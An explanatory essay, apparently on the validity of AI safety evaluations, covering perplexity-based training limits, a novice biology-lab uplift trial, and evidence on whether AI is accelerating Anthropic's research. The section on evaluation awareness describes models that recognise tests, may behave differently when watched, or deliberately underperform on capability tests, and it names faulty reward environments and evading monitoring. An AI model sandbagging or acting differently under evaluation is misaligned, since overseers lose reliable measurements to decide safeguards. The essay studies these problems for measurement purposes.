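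Kaplan's remaining objection is that if the limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make a model pursue goals its developers never intended. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks with rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. For Messick, a harmful consequence counts against a test's validity if it comes from a flaw in the test. The shift to reinforcement learning would meet that condition, because developers would make it in response to perplexity's failure to measure reinforcement learning.

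Loss also lacks measurement invariance across companies. Each company measures it on its own code, and The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan considers the two scales incomparable. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which affects the loss per token. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 225. If the first has a loss of 0.90 per token, the second has a loss of 1.00, although it predicts the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve that problem, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create a shared test set.

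A shared test set still wouldn't show how far a model exceeds human ability, which is what Altman and Brockman wanted to limit. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models of the time predicted the next token better than people did. Models therefore surpassed people on this measure long before they could do most human work.

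These objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". According to Larsen and colleagues, he also named four difficulties himself:

1. Comparing companies is hard.
2. A given perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability.
3. The measure misses advances made outside pretraining.
4. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

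The second problem is the most damaging for a safety limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers could agree to stop training at a loss of 0.70 and find that the dangerous ability had already appeared at 0.72.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, because it would slow development and give companies a basic standard to improve. They worry more that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, so progress could be very rapid if someone then broke or relaxed it. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a perplexity limit would come too late to prevent one.

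Kaplan would use three measures besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover far more of what people fear, but they make developers depend on tests of finished models, which have their own validity problems.

### Models that suspect a test

A test of behaviour is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It matters most in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance by giving it a chance to sabotage their work. If a model considers in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in such an evaluation, the results may not show how it behaves elsewhere.

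That figure alone wouldn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, since it might have behaved the same way anyway. But it would make the results hard to interpret. In 1,000 cases, the model would fail to raise the possibility of a test in only about 40. Even if it misbehaved in 1 per cent of those, the most likely number of incidents would be zero. The 40 cases might also be unusual in other ways, so comparing them with the rest would not establish whether suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its assessment.

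In Kane's terms, evaluation awareness threatens the extrapolation step. Repeating the test won't help, since a model that recognises it every time will give consistent and possibly misleading results. Researchers could run the same task in a realistic setting and an obviously artificial one, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A large difference would be clear evidence of a problem. If they found none, the model might still have recognised both as tests.

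Evaluation awareness affects tests of ability less directly, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks. But it could deliberately do badly, which would lead the developer to apply too few safeguards. Scores can also be too low because the testers don't bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

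### Novices in a laboratory

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Models do very well on written biology questions, but a person also needs practical skill to carry out an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI can make up for a lack of that skill. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with help from AI models or with the internet alone. The tasks were individually harmless but together represented the main steps of producing a virus.

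Of the people with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. This difference was far from statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. None of these differences was significant either.

This trial is much closer to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons than a written exam is, because it measures how much a model helps people with little training. Its results disagreed with the exams', and by Campbell and Fiske's standards, such disagreement between two very different methods of measuring the same danger is a warning about relying on the exams. But the trial doesn't show that AI help was useless. Only about nine people across both groups completed the core tasks, so that measure could have detected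 only a very large effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared the following February, after developers had released better models. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait for a trial like this, but it could use the results to check which faster tests best predict how much a model helps real people.

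### A threshold met by expectation

Even with all its own data, a company can find it hard to tell whether it has crossed a threshold such as Anthropic's for automated research. One way to cross that threshold is for AI progress to become twice as fast, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for 81-fold growth. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the rate of progress, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips.

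On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company had published a statement the day before saying that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns where the company's research is heading and the second concerns a single model. The policy allows for this, since the threshold applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling.

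METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published its own assessment five days earlier, after eleven weeks inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6.

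METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described exceeding two as "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner notes, however, that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

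These estimates are too uncertain to show whether progress has doubled, and reporting them to more decimal places won't change that. The answer also depends on the scale, because a point on such an index may not represent the same amount of progress at every level. OpenAI's loss figures, which use a different scale, imply a sevenfold acceleration at that company.

Even a true doubling in the rate of progress would not show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore have an effect about as large as the one Anthropic's threshold is meant to detect. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by also comparing progress with the fastest sustained rate observed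 before AI contributed significantly.

The best evidence that AI is causing the acceleration would come from experiments. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with and without its latest models, give each team the same amount of compute, and compare results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its compute. The compute figures would help rule out extra chips as the explanation. A rising share of work done by AI would be weaker evidence, because AI could write nearly all the code without speeding up the slowest part of the research.

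If the acceleration has another cause, companies whose researchers use AI much less should speed up by a similar amount, and progress should slow again once developers have exhausted the gains from the latest training method. METR's lower figure for all developers doesn't settle this. One explanation METR considers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress.

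Anthropic needs different evidence for its claim about expected progress, namely forecasts that turn out to be right. The public can't check such forecasts yet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner notes that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. Once those models exist, METR could compare their results with the forecasts and publish the forecasts' accuracy without revealing how Anthropic built the models.

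Anthropic still had good reason to act before then. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof of a doubling will already have spent months working at the faster pace. If the forecast is wrong, the main downside is extra security work, record-keeping and outside review.
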